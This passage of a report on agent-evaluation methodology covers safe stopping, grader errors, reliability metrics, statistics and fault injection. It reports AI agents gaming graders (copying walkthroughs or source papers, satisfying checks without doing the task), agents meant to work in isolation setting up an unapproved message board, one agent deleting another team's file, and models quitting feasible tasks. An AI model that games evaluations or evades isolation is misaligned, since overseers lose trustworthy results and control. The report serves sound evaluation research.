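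The log should also record an agent's attempts to stop that the test program did not carry out. In one incident that Bouke reviewed, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times, and the run still ended with an out-of-scope effect. Without a record of these attempts, the agent would look as persistent as one that never tried to stop.

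Stopping isn't always right. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, labelled 32 cases in its MALT dataset in which models gave up on tasks with ample resources left. If every early stop counts as good behaviour, an agent can look safe by doing very little. Evaluators should decide in advance which tasks are feasible within scope and report safe stops separately for feasible and infeasible tasks. FeasiGen, a benchmark in Bouke's review, makes tasks infeasible by removing a tool they need. Across nine models, agents wrongly carried on in 23.5% to 73.9% of its 1,036 infeasible tasks.

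Feasibility labels also help explain out-of-scope behaviour. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation set up an unapproved message board during a hacking evaluation. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Bouke calculates that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

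(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Some of the 198 may have been very hard rather than impossible, so the ratio does not isolate the effect of impossibility. It still suggests that evaluators who mix solvable and unsolvable tasks without labelling them could easily misjudge the cause of the problems they see.

### What 102 evaluations recorded

Most published evaluations do not record enough to separate these outcomes. Bouke searched preprint listings, conference proceedings and the publications of developers and safety institutes for agent evaluations dated from January 2025 to 26 September 2026, stopping when two consecutive rounds found nothing new. Bouke found 102 multi-step evaluations that each measured at least one relevant behaviour, such as unauthorised actions or stopping on infeasible tasks, and answered the same questions about each.

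| What the audit found | Evaluations out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Recorded an out-of-scope effect or a violation of the task's specification | 87 |
| Treated safe stopping as an outcome of its own | 26 |
| Did both | 20 |
| Distinguished blocked attempts from effects, at least partly | 23 |
| Did not separate an exhausted budget from failure | 79 |
| Did not state whether the agent knew its budget | 90 |

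The evaluations counted attempts in 17 different units, and none released everything needed to estimate how the risks build up across attempts.

These counts are approximate. One auditor did the main extraction, reading 67 of the evaluations in full, 29 in part or through another source, and only the abstracts of the other 6. A second coder independently re-coded a sample of 30. The two agreed in 87% of cases on whether an evaluation recorded safe stopping, but in only 50% on what its attempt unit was. A third pass over 50 evaluations changed 108 of the first auditor's 550 answers, about a fifth, while the other 52 evaluations kept their original coding. The count of 79 also includes evaluations that didn't mention the distinction, and the count of 87 combines violating the specification with acting outside the agent's scope, which a report should keep separate. For example, an agent that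 fakes a test result has violated the specification but may have touched nothing outside its scope.

The audit questions come from Bouke's own model, so they favour what that model requires. But the main finding held even when Bouke counted every partial or unclear answer as a yes. The number of evaluations that treated both outcomes as distinct rose only from 20 to 27.

### Successes that do not survive review

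A grader can also pass a run that did not achieve its objective. CAISI found that agents in its own tests cheated in two main ways. Some obtained the solution from a source that would not exist in real use, as when GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough of a hacking challenge and submitted the answer from it. Others satisfied the grader without doing the task. GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular flaw to make a server unresponsive, but it overwhelmed the server with random data instead. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of the benchmarks, and failed attempts to cheat were much more common.

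Cheating rates differ widely between current models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between the models that cheat least mean little. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

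Readers can't subtract these rates from a success rate on another benchmark, because the scenarios are different and Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than false successes. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Under the six categories, the deletion is an out-of-scope effect even if the grader was working perfectly.

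How evaluators score runs in which the model cheated can determine the headline figure. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, which is METR's standard rule, and at more than 270 hours when cheating counted as success. Discarding the cheated runs gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because discarding those runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

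Review can have a similar effect on a plain success rate. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examines 960 runs by two models on a benchmark called Frontier Science. It classes 331 of the 494 passes as misleading, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. Counting them as failures would cut the success rate from 51% to 17%. The agents might have solved some of those tasks without the paper, so 17% is the rate of clean successes, not an estimate of what the models can do.

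A faulty grader can inflate a score even when the agent is honest. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes how MedAgentBench, a benchmark built on simulated medical records, returns a success message when an agent requests a change to a record, although no record changes. Its grader checks the agent's request, not the state of the records. The maintainers chose and documented this simplification, but a reader who sees only the score could assume that the agent had updated the records.

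Graders also reject acceptable work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited failed runs on five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The grader had rejected acceptable work in 10.7% of the audited runs, and the task was broken in 4.7%, for instance because a website had started to block automated visitors. If evaluators review only the passes, their corrections can only lower the success rate.

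No single method of review catches everything. The AI monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested found 86% to 89% of the cheating on the simpler LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. Asking the agent is also unreliable, since models in AISI's tests described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. CAISI got better results by giving AI reviewers the intended solution and combining several reviewers' judgements, with people checking what they flagged. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can tell when an agent uses one. The program can reliably count uses of the planted shortcuts, but an agent may still find others.

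A report should give the success rate before and after review, with the number of runs changed and the reason for each change. For the 200 valid nominal runs of the invented support agent, it might look like this:

| Invented review result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Passed by the graders | 160 |
| Removed because the draft listed every possible delivery date to satisfy the grader | 3 |
| Removed because the grader accepted a wrong answer | 5 |
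| Added because the grader rejected a correct answer | 2 |
| Task successes after review | 154 |
| Of these, runs with an out-of-scope effect | 4 |
| Completions within scope | 150 |

Task success falls from 80% to 77%, and completion within scope is 75%. The other 50 runs consist of 20 safe stops, 6 out-of-scope effects (including the 4 in the table), 9 exhausted budgets and 15 other failures. Two of the 40 tasks were infeasible by design, and the agent stopped safely in 8 of their 10 runs. The remaining 12 safe stops were on feasible tasks. The three runs that the machine failure interrupted are invalid, and the report lists them separately.

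## Reporting success under normal conditions

The nominal table covers the runs in which the evaluator disturbs nothing. The table below is based on the proposal of Paduraru and colleagues and compares two governance variants of the invented support agent. In the first variant, every tool call goes straight through. The second has a policy layer, which the proposal calls a policy shield, that allows, rewrites or blocks each call. The second variant's 154 successes are those that remained after review.

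| Invented nominal results | No governance | Policy shield |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 120 of 200 runs (60%) | 154 of 200 runs (77%) |
| pass@5 | 31 of 40 tasks (77.5%) | 36 of 40 tasks (90%) |
| pass^5 | 15 of 40 tasks (37.5%) | 24 of 40 tasks (60%) |
| Runs that never terminated | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | 9 of 200 (4.5%) |
| Steps per run, median (90th percentile) | 8 (17) | 10 (24) |
| Tool calls per run, median (90th percentile) | 6 (14) | 7 (19) |
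| Tokens per successful run | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Two of the 40 tasks are infeasible by design, so no agent could score above 95% in the first three rows.

### Best case and worst case over repeated runs

pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k runs, and pass^k is the share that it solves in every one of them. Both are necessary because agents with the same success rate can behave very differently. Suppose that one agent always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the others, while a second agent has a 0.6 chance of solving any task on any run.

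| Agent | Success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 60% of tasks | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Solves every task with probability 0.6 | 60% | 99.0% | 7.8% |

The second agent solves any given task with probability 0.6, so it solves a task five times in a row with probability 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, and fails it five times in a row with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%. A company could deploy the first agent for the tasks it can do and give the rest to people. It could not divide the work this way with the second agent, which is unreliable on every task.

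The proposal's Success@k is another name for pass@k, the best-case measure. A report that followed the proposal exactly would show 60% and 99.0% for the second agent, making it look better than the first. Evaluators should therefore add pass^k. They also need to state k, because a larger k can only raise pass@k and lower pass^k. An agent that solves each task 99% of the time has a pass^5 of 95% but a pass^100 of only 37%.

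pass@k describes what a user will get only if somebody can tell which attempt was good and the bad attempts do no harm. A person could choose the best of five draft replies, but an agent that issues refunds has to get each one right the first time.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. Each run produced a program that the researchers could score on data the agent had never seen. Keeping the best of three runs reliably gave a better program than making one run, but the researchers first had to reject runs that broke the task's data rules. Only 10 of 312 runs broke them, but those 10 included the seven highest scores, so choosing by score alone would tend to pick a run that broke the rules.

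If the evaluators have more than k runs per task, they should use all of them. For a task with c successes in m runs, Bjarnason and colleagues use

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

and average each over the tasks. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. With 3 successes in 5 runs, there are 10 possible pairs of runs. In 9 of them at least one run succeeded, so pass@2 is 0.9, and in 3 of them both did, so pass^2 is 0.3. Squaring the observed success rate would give 0.36 for pass^2, which is too high on average because chance variation in the rate inflates its square.

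### What repeated runs show about real agents

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each combination of model, scaffold and temperature ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one scaffold, the coding model DeepSWE-Preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five runs (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). Devstral 2, a stronger model, averaged 63.5% with the other scaffold, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

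Runs on the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their tokens. In one case, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

With one scaffold, setting the temperature to 0 lowered DeepSWE-Preview's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4% and did not make its scores any steadier. An evaluator who lowers the temperature to get steadier scores may therefore test a worse agent than the one people will use.

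The measure can also change which model ranks first. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu et al., 2026) ran each task three times and reported an average score, pass@3 and pass^3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass^3, at 70.4%. A buyer who wants an agent to work unattended would care more about pass^3.

### Putting consistency into one number

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores consistency separately from success. Its twelve metrics also cover robustness, predictability and safety. The researchers ran each task five times, using 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 airline tasks from the benchmark τ-bench that earlier reviewers had found free of errors. The study originally covered 14 models, according to Princeton University's comment to NIST, and the version published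 at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 covers 15.

Over 24 months of releases, models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Outcome consistency, which measures whether repeated runs on a task all succeed or all fail, stayed low for every model.

The formula for outcome consistency has changed, so readers should check which version a figure comes from. An earlier preprint divided the variance of a task's outcomes by the largest variance possible at that task's success rate. If outcomes can only be 0 or 1, the variance at a success rate of p is always p(1 − p), so the ratio was 1 for any task with mixed results, whether the agent succeeded in one run out of five or four. The printed formula in effect counted the tasks whose runs all agreed.

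The ICML version, which thanks four readers for spotting the mistake, divides by 0.25, the largest variance that any success rate allows. This gives

outcome consistency = 1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

for each task, averaged over the tasks. A task with four successes in five runs now scores 0.36 instead of 0, and a task with three scores 0.04. For the invented agent, the correction raises the score from 0.60 to 0.69 without governance and from 0.70 to 0.76 with the policy shield.

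Even the corrected score is too high on average when there are few runs, because luck alone makes some tasks look consistent. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.2 over many tasks with five runs each, although its true score is 0. A task that the agent fails every time also scores a perfect 1. This may partly explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, though Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can find more ways to solve a task. pass@5 and pass^5 are easier to interpret because they show whether the agent consistently succeeds or consistently fails.

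Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold per benchmark and set the temperature to 0 wherever the model allowed it. They note that this may make the agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

### How certain the success rate is

Paduraru and colleagues recommend a Wilson interval or the similar Clopper–Pearson interval for rates. The Wilson interval is

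(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It works better than the familiar "plus or minus" formula when a rate is near 0% or 100%. If all 50 runs succeed, the familiar formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%.

For the 120 successes in 200 ungoverned runs, the Wilson interval is 53% to 67%. This assumes the runs are independent, but the five runs on each email probably resemble each other.

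The within-task correlation, also called the intraclass correlation, measures how much runs on the same task resemble each other. It is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. It equals 1 if all runs on a task agree and some tasks succeed while others fail. If every task has the same chance of success, it is 0. With m runs per task and a correlation of ρ, the runs carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

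effective sample = number of runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

A correlation of 0.6 reduces the effective sample size from 200 runs to 200 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 59. Using 59 for n in the Wilson formula widens the interval to about 47% to 72%.

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each GAIA question. Correlations ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On the 86 questions of medium difficulty, GPT-5 succeeded in 54.2% of runs, with an interval from 44.9% to 63.5%. Treating its 5,504 runs as independent would have given an interval from about 53% to 56%, about one-seventh as wide as it should be. The paper's recommendations include the formula for independent runs, which readers shouldn't copy.

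Evaluators can estimate the correlation from their own runs:

1. Calculate the variance of the outcomes within each task and average it over the tasks. The ungoverned agent's value is 0.0975.
2. Calculate the variance of the 40 tasks' success rates, which is 0.166.
3. Subtract the first figure divided by the number of runs per task, because chance variation between runs also makes the tasks' rates differ. This leaves 0.147.
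4. Divide the result by itself plus the first figure: 0.147 / (0.147 + 0.0975) = 0.60.

Mustahsan and colleagues omit the third step, the subtraction, which probably explains most of the fall in their estimates as they added runs. For example, GPT-4o's correlation on the medium questions fell from 0.71 with two runs per question to 0.66 with 64. If the true value is 0.66, omitting the subtraction would give almost exactly 0.71 with two runs.

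They also use the correlation to grade reliability and call values below 0.5 poor. The correlation depends on how much the tasks differ as well as on the agent, so it isn't suited to grading reliability. An agent that solves every task 95% of the time would have a correlation of 0 and get the worst grade. On FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that draw on several documents, GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4o (77% against 64%) but had the lower correlation (0.50 against 0.74). One reason is that the questions differed less in difficulty for GPT-5.

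#### Two ways to allow for repeated runs

A clustered standard error treats each task as one observation. The evaluator takes the standard deviation of the 40 tasks' success rates, divides it by √40, and multiplies by 1.96 to get the margin of error. For the ungoverned agent, the interval is 47% to 73%.

The other method, a bootstrap over tasks, also works for figures that are not simple averages, such as tokens per successful run. A program draws 40 tasks at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and includes all five runs of every task it draws. It recalculates the figure, repeats this several thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the evaluators deliberately chose ten tasks per category, the program should draw ten from each. That would narrow the interval in the invented example to about 50% to 70%, because the mix of categories would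 no longer vary between draws.

Paduraru and colleagues would resample individual runs instead of tasks. Like applying the Wilson formula to all 200 runs, this wrongly treats five attempts at one email as attempts at five different emails.

pass^5 needs no correction because each task contributes a single yes or no. The ordinary Wilson interval for the ungoverned agent's 15 tasks out of 40 is 24% to 53%.

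Neither the clustered standard error nor the bootstrap works if every run succeeds, because all tasks then have the same success rate and the margin of error is zero. A cautious evaluator can count tasks instead of runs. If all 50 runs across ten tasks succeed, the Wilson interval for 10 out of 10 tasks is 72% to 100%, much wider than the 93% to 100% for 50 independent runs.

#### These tasks or tasks like them

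The right interval also depends on what the success rate is meant to describe. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the institute's statistical report AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Generalized accuracy is less certain because a different selection of questions might have been easier or harder. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

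All three intervals for the ungoverned agent's 60% come from the same runs:

| Assumption | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| The 40 tasks are the only ones that matter | 56% to 64% |
| All 200 runs are independent | 53% to 67% |
| The 40 tasks are a sample of similar tasks | 47% to 72% |

The middle interval is too wide for the first purpose and too narrow for the third. A company that wants to know how the agent will handle next month's email needs the third interval, which is valid only if the test emails resemble the future ones.

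NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model together. In NIST's tests, mixed models often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the data. The tests covered 22 language models and three question-answering benchmarks, so the value of mixed models for small sets of agent tasks is less clear. For most agent evaluations, clustered standard errors or a bootstrap over tasks are simpler starting points.

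### Choosing the number of tasks and runs

For a fixed number of runs, more tasks give a more precise success rate than more runs per task. Mustahsan and colleagues derive this from

variance of the success rate = B/n + W/(n × m)

where n is the number of tasks, m is the number of runs per task, B is the variance between tasks and W is the variance within them. If n × m is fixed, so is the second term, and only more tasks can reduce the first.

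Four ways of spending 200 runs, with a success rate of 60% and a within-task correlation of 0.6, show the size of the effect:

| Tasks × runs per task | Effective sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 | 200 | 53% to 67% |
| 100 × 2 | 125 | 51% to 68% |
| 40 × 5 | 59 | 47% to 72% |
| 20 × 10 | 31 | 43% to 75% |

Running the same tasks more times soon adds little. With 40 tasks run five times each, the effective sample size is 59. Unlimited runs would raise it only to 67, while adding 40 more tasks with five runs each would double it to 118.

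Running 200 tasks once each would not show how consistently the agent succeeds at the same task, and someone has to write and check each one. A sensible approach is to choose k first, based on how often the agent will face the same kind of task, and run each task at least k times. The rest of the budget can go to more tasks.

Evaluators who want to detect a difference between two agents on the same tasks can use the power analysis of Bjarnason and colleagues. The number of complete passes over the benchmark that each agent needs is

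2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the score between passes and Δ is the difference to detect. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In their experiment, σ was typically 1.5 percentage points, so detecting a difference of 2 points takes 9 passes and detecting 1 point takes 36. Each pass covers 500 tasks, so even the easier comparison requires 4,500 runs per agent.

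Single-pass scores varied by up to 6 points, so a gain of 2 or 3 points between one pass of an old agent and one pass of a new version could easily be luck.

Scores on smaller test sets vary more between passes. For the invented ungoverned agent, σ is about 4.9 points over 40 tasks. If the other variant's scores vary as much, five passes of each variant can reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. That threshold applies to repeated passes over the same 40 tasks and does not account for variation across other tasks.

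A team that cares about only one task needs many runs of that task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on their flight-delay task. They scored each resulting program by AUC, the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Among runs that followed the rules, the typical standard deviation between runs of the same combination was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 difference between the best and worst combinations' averages. When they compared two combinations by averaging three runs of each, the weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time.

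The researchers estimate that telling apart two agents that use the same model would take about 39 to 113 runs per agent, based on the largest gap they saw for each of two models. Since they chose those gaps after seeing the data, a team planning a new test should start from the smallest difference that would change its decision. The study also shows the limits of testing one task in depth. When the same programs were scored on flights from the following year, only a third of their improvement over the starting program remained.

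### Termination, steps and cost

The support agent's runs that never terminated are those that exhausted a budget, such as time or tokens. There were 9 with the policy shield and 5 without governance, possibly because the agent keeps proposing actions that the policy layer blocks. The evaluators could check this in the traces.

If the evaluators raised the limit from 30 steps to 60, some of the nine runs might finish, while others might use twice as many tokens and still not finish. Paduraru and colleagues suggest publishing the distribution of steps to termination, which would help readers distinguish slow runs from endless ones.

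The number of steps and tool calls shows how much work an agent does, but a low number isn't always good. An agent that gives up after two steps looks efficient, so readers should check these figures against task success. Step counts also depend on how a step is defined, because a scaffold that groups several calls into one step will seem to need fewer steps for the same work.

Averages can hide large differences between runs. Rabanser and colleagues measured how much cost, time and the number of calls varied between runs of the same task, and found high variance in token and compute use, especially on GAIA. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of the same project, describes the agents as allocating effort unpredictably. The invented table therefore gives the 90th percentile as well as the median. If a team budgeted for the shielded agent's median of 10 steps, it would be at least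 14 steps short on one run in ten.

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) records other useful information about each run of a coding agent: why the run ended, its cost, its latency and the share of input that came from a cache. It also records each tool's success rate, which can show that most of an agent's extra calls go to one tool that keeps failing.

"Tokens per successful run" sounds like the average length of a successful run, but Paduraru and colleagues define it as

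total tokens in all runs / number of successful runs

Tokens per success is the total number of tokens used in all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. This is the right figure for estimating the cost of a solved task, but it can hide a rise in the tokens used per run. In the invented results, the ungoverned agent used 6.0 million tokens for 120 successes, and the shielded agent used 7.7 million for 154. Both used 50,000 tokens per success, but the average run used 28% more tokens with the shield (38,500 instead of 30,000). If many of the extra successes are quick refusals of misuse, an ordinary parcel enquiry may also use more tokens with the shield.

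Token counts don't translate directly into money, because providers usually charge less for input that they have recently processed and kept in a cache. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated from list prices that one job cost $0.08 per run with an agent called pi and $1.86 with Claude Code, using the same model from the same provider. Most of the gap came from a difference in the share of input that the provider served from its cache. Reports should therefore list cached input, other input and output separately, with the prices and the date.

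### Results by task category

The invented policy shield raises overall success from 60% to 77%, but the agent does worse in two of the four categories.

| Invented successes, out of 50 runs per category | No governance | Policy shield | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 45 (90%) | 43 (86%) | −2 |
| Multi-step planning | 35 (70%) | 32 (64%) | −3 |
| Policy-constrained | 30 (60%) | 38 (76%) | +8 |
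| Misuse | 10 (20%) | 41 (82%) | +31 |
| All categories, out of 200 | 120 (60%) | 154 (77%) | +34 |

Misuse tasks account for 31 of the 34 additional successes. Without them, the unshielded agent succeeded in 110 of 150 runs and the shielded agent in 113. The headline gain of 17 points therefore comes mainly from the shielded agent refusing requests it should refuse. That may be an excellent reason to use the shield, but it doesn't mean customers with ordinary questions will get better answers.

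The equal category sizes also affect the comparison. Suppose that 70% of a real inbox consists of tool-use tasks, 20% of planning tasks, 8% of policy-constrained tasks and 2% of misuse. These shares are invented too. Weighting the category results by them gives

no governance: 0.70 × 90% + 0.20 × 70% + 0.08 × 60% + 0.02 × 20% = 82%

policy shield: 0.70 × 86% + 0.20 × 64% + 0.08 × 76% + 0.02 × 82% = 81%

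The ungoverned agent is now slightly ahead, although no run has changed. This does not make it the better choice, because sending a stranger somebody's home address does far more harm than failing to find a parcel. Success rates weight both failures equally, so the deployer has to judge separately how much harm each one does. Publishing the results for each category at least lets readers weight them by their own mix of tasks.

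The declines in tool use and planning could easily be due to chance. With ten tasks per category and a within-task correlation of 0.6, 50 runs provide about as much information as 15 independent ones. The interval for tool use is then about 66% to 98% without governance and 61% to 96% with the shield. The evaluators would need to test the difference between the variants directly before attributing two lost successes to the shield, but they also can't claim that the shield leaves ordinary work unaffected.

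Results from small categories can mislead in real benchmarks as well. Ye and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest pass^3 on multi-turn dialogue, at 65.8%, but only the seventh-highest on general office workflows, at 55.9%. The dialogue group has only 38 tasks, compared with 161 in the workflow group, so each dialogue task is worth 2.6 points and one or two could change a model's rank.

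Evaluators should choose the categories before they see the results. There are many ways to divide 40 tasks into categories, and some will make almost any change to the agent look helpful or harmful. Each category's row should give the number of tasks as well as the number of runs.

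## Reporting injected faults and how well they were contained

The nominal results describe the invented support agent only when the customer database and the shipping service work properly. Fault-injection results depend heavily on the choice of faults. An agent that handles a brief timeout may fail if a tool disappears for the rest of the run, so readers need a description of the faults to interpret any score.

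### Describing the faults

The description of an injected fault starts with its location, such as a tool, the retrieval system or the shared memory. When several agents work together, the fault can also be in the messages between them.

Losing a message does more damage at some points in a run than at others. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran 100 tasks through three arrangements of cooperating agents. On website-administration tasks, two of the arrangements still succeeded in 34.7% to 75.9% of runs when the fault injector removed a tool's reply, because the agents could often fetch the data again. The same two arrangements never succeeded when the injector removed the evidence that one agent passed to another near the end of a run. The third arrangement also sent a copy of the evidence straight to the agent that made the final decision. The injector did not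 touch that copy, and 94.4% to 100% of runs succeeded.

The report should also say whether each fault was loud, meaning it produced an error message such as a timeout, or quiet, meaning it returned something that looked normal but was wrong or incomplete.

Persistence is how long a fault lasts. A transient fault affects one call and then clears, an intermittent fault comes and goes, and a permanent fault lasts until someone repairs it. An agent can overcome a transient fault by retrying, but with a permanent fault it needs to use another tool or stop safely.

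Evaluators can set the frequency of faults as a probability per call or as a number per run. With a probability of 0.2 per call, an agent that makes 2 calls has a 36% chance of meeting at least one fault, and one that makes 14 calls has a 96% chance. A governance variant that needs more calls would therefore face a harder test. Injecting one fault per run avoids this and makes it easier to see what each fault caused.

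Different types of fault can occur at different points in a run even when evaluators schedule them by the same rule. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on multi-step tasks and injected one fault per run, at the first suitable call after a set step. Timeouts and wrong values occurred at a median of step 2. Missing tools and renamed parameters occurred at a median of step 5, because the injector had to wait for the agent to call one particular tool. A difference in results between those types could partly reflect when the faults occurred.

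A seeded schedule repeats the injector's random choices, but the agent's behaviour determines which calls those choices affect. Two runs with the same seed can therefore encounter different faults, so the trace should record each injected fault. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that adds a marker to the trace with the type of fault, the rule that triggered it and the decision taken. Evaluators should hide these markers from the agent, because they would reveal the test.

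#### The control arm

In the control arm, the injector is installed but does nothing. These runs show whether the injector itself slows the agent down or changes its results, and how much runs differ by chance.

Kraishan found that two undisturbed runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A run with a timeout ended in the same state as an undisturbed run 59.6% of the time. Nearly all of the 40% mismatch after timeouts therefore occurs without them, but a reader who saw only the timeout figure might blame timeouts for all of it.

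Zhou and colleagues use a measure that needs the same check. They take the faulted runs whose undisturbed counterpart succeeded and report the share that failed. If an agent had a 60% chance of success on every run and a fault had no effect on it, the measure would still show a 40% loss. Evaluators can find out how much of a loss is due to chance by comparing two sets of undisturbed runs in the same way.

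Chance can also distort measurements of delay. Seyedghorban and colleagues added a single one-second delay to a model call in ChatDev, a group of agents that writes software. Total running time rose by an average of 48 seconds, but the median rise was only 14. A few slow runs probably account for much of the average rise, and some of them might have been slow without the delay.

#### A fault plan for the invented agent

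The evaluators of the support agent schedule one fault in each of 200 runs of the variant with the policy shield.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Place | Customer database and shipping service; the agent has no retrieval system or shared memory and works alone |
| Type | Timeout, missing tool, partial reply and wrong value, with 50 runs each |
| Persistence | A missing tool stays missing for the rest of the run; the other faults affect one call |
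| Frequency | One fault per run |
| Schedule | First suitable call after a randomly chosen step, with seeds 1 to 5; the trace records every fault that fires |
| Control arm | 200 further runs with the injector installed but inactive |
| Time allowed | 3 steps to detect the fault and 3 more to respond |

### A fault mix based on real problem reports

Evaluators often invent the mix of faults they inject. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) derived theirs from public discussions of problems with tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. For *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, they collected threads from 1,774 open-source repositories and used a language model to sort 57,240 of them by type of failure and persistence. About a quarter of the sorted threads described a failure. In the resulting mix, 71.2% of the faults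 are explicit errors, 19.1% are wrong or malformed content, and 9.7% are delays or hangs. Across all three types, 91.3% of the faults are permanent.

Their program, MCP-Injector, sits between the agent and its tools and requires no changes to either. They used it to test two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, each with three scaffolds, on 25 tasks with three seeds. Every combination ran without the injector, with the injector inactive, and with the fault mix, for a total of 1,350 runs, or "cells". The inactive injector made no statistically significant difference to the scores.

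A language model scored each finished run five times from 0 to 10, and the researchers used the median. Runs that timed out or crashed under faults scored 0. The average task completion score fell from 8.08 with the injector inactive to 3.23 with faults, a drop of 4.85 points (95% interval 4.48 to 5.22), or 60%.

The share of runs that finished fell from 98% with the injector inactive to 93% under faults. Among runs that finished under both conditions, the score fell by 57%, so a report that gave only completion rates would have missed most of the damage.

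The larger model showed no sign of tolerating faults better. Under faults, it kept almost the same estimated share of its fault-free score as the smaller model did (difference −0.009, interval −0.39 to 0.37), but the interval is wide enough that either model could have a considerable advantage. The larger model finished 91.1% of its runs under faults and the smaller model 95.6%, a gap that could be due to chance. The larger model's finished runs scored slightly higher, at 3.68 against 3.26. Both models come from one family, so the result is weak evidence about model size in general.

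The choice of scaffold may matter more, but the evidence is weak. Agents using the LangChain scaffold lost less than the others, but they also encountered an average of only 2.3 faults per run, compared with 8.6 for a scaffold that plans several calls at a time. The researchers therefore could not fully separate the effect of better error handling from that of encountering fewer faults.

#### What the 60% drop measures

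MCP-Injector randomly selects a fault when the agent first calls a tool, and a permanent fault then affects every later call to any tool. The probability of selecting a permanent explicit error is 65.6%. When this happens, all the tools return errors until the end of the run, so neither a retry nor another tool can help. The mix of faults is based on real reports, many of which presumably concerned one broken tool while others still worked. People are also more likely to report a fault that persists, so Iannillo and colleagues call their mix a stress profile.

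The best response to such a fault is often a safe stop, but the judge gave little credit for one. In a map-search task, an agent told the user that the search tool was unavailable and offered to try another approach, and it scored 0 on every measure. In a unit-conversion task, an agent called no tools, worked out the answers from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Part of the 60% therefore reflects how the judge scored honest stops and unsupported answers.

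The study also reveals very little about brief faults. Transient and intermittent faults produced only 9 of the 1,905 faults that fired.

### Why Rabanser and colleagues found little effect

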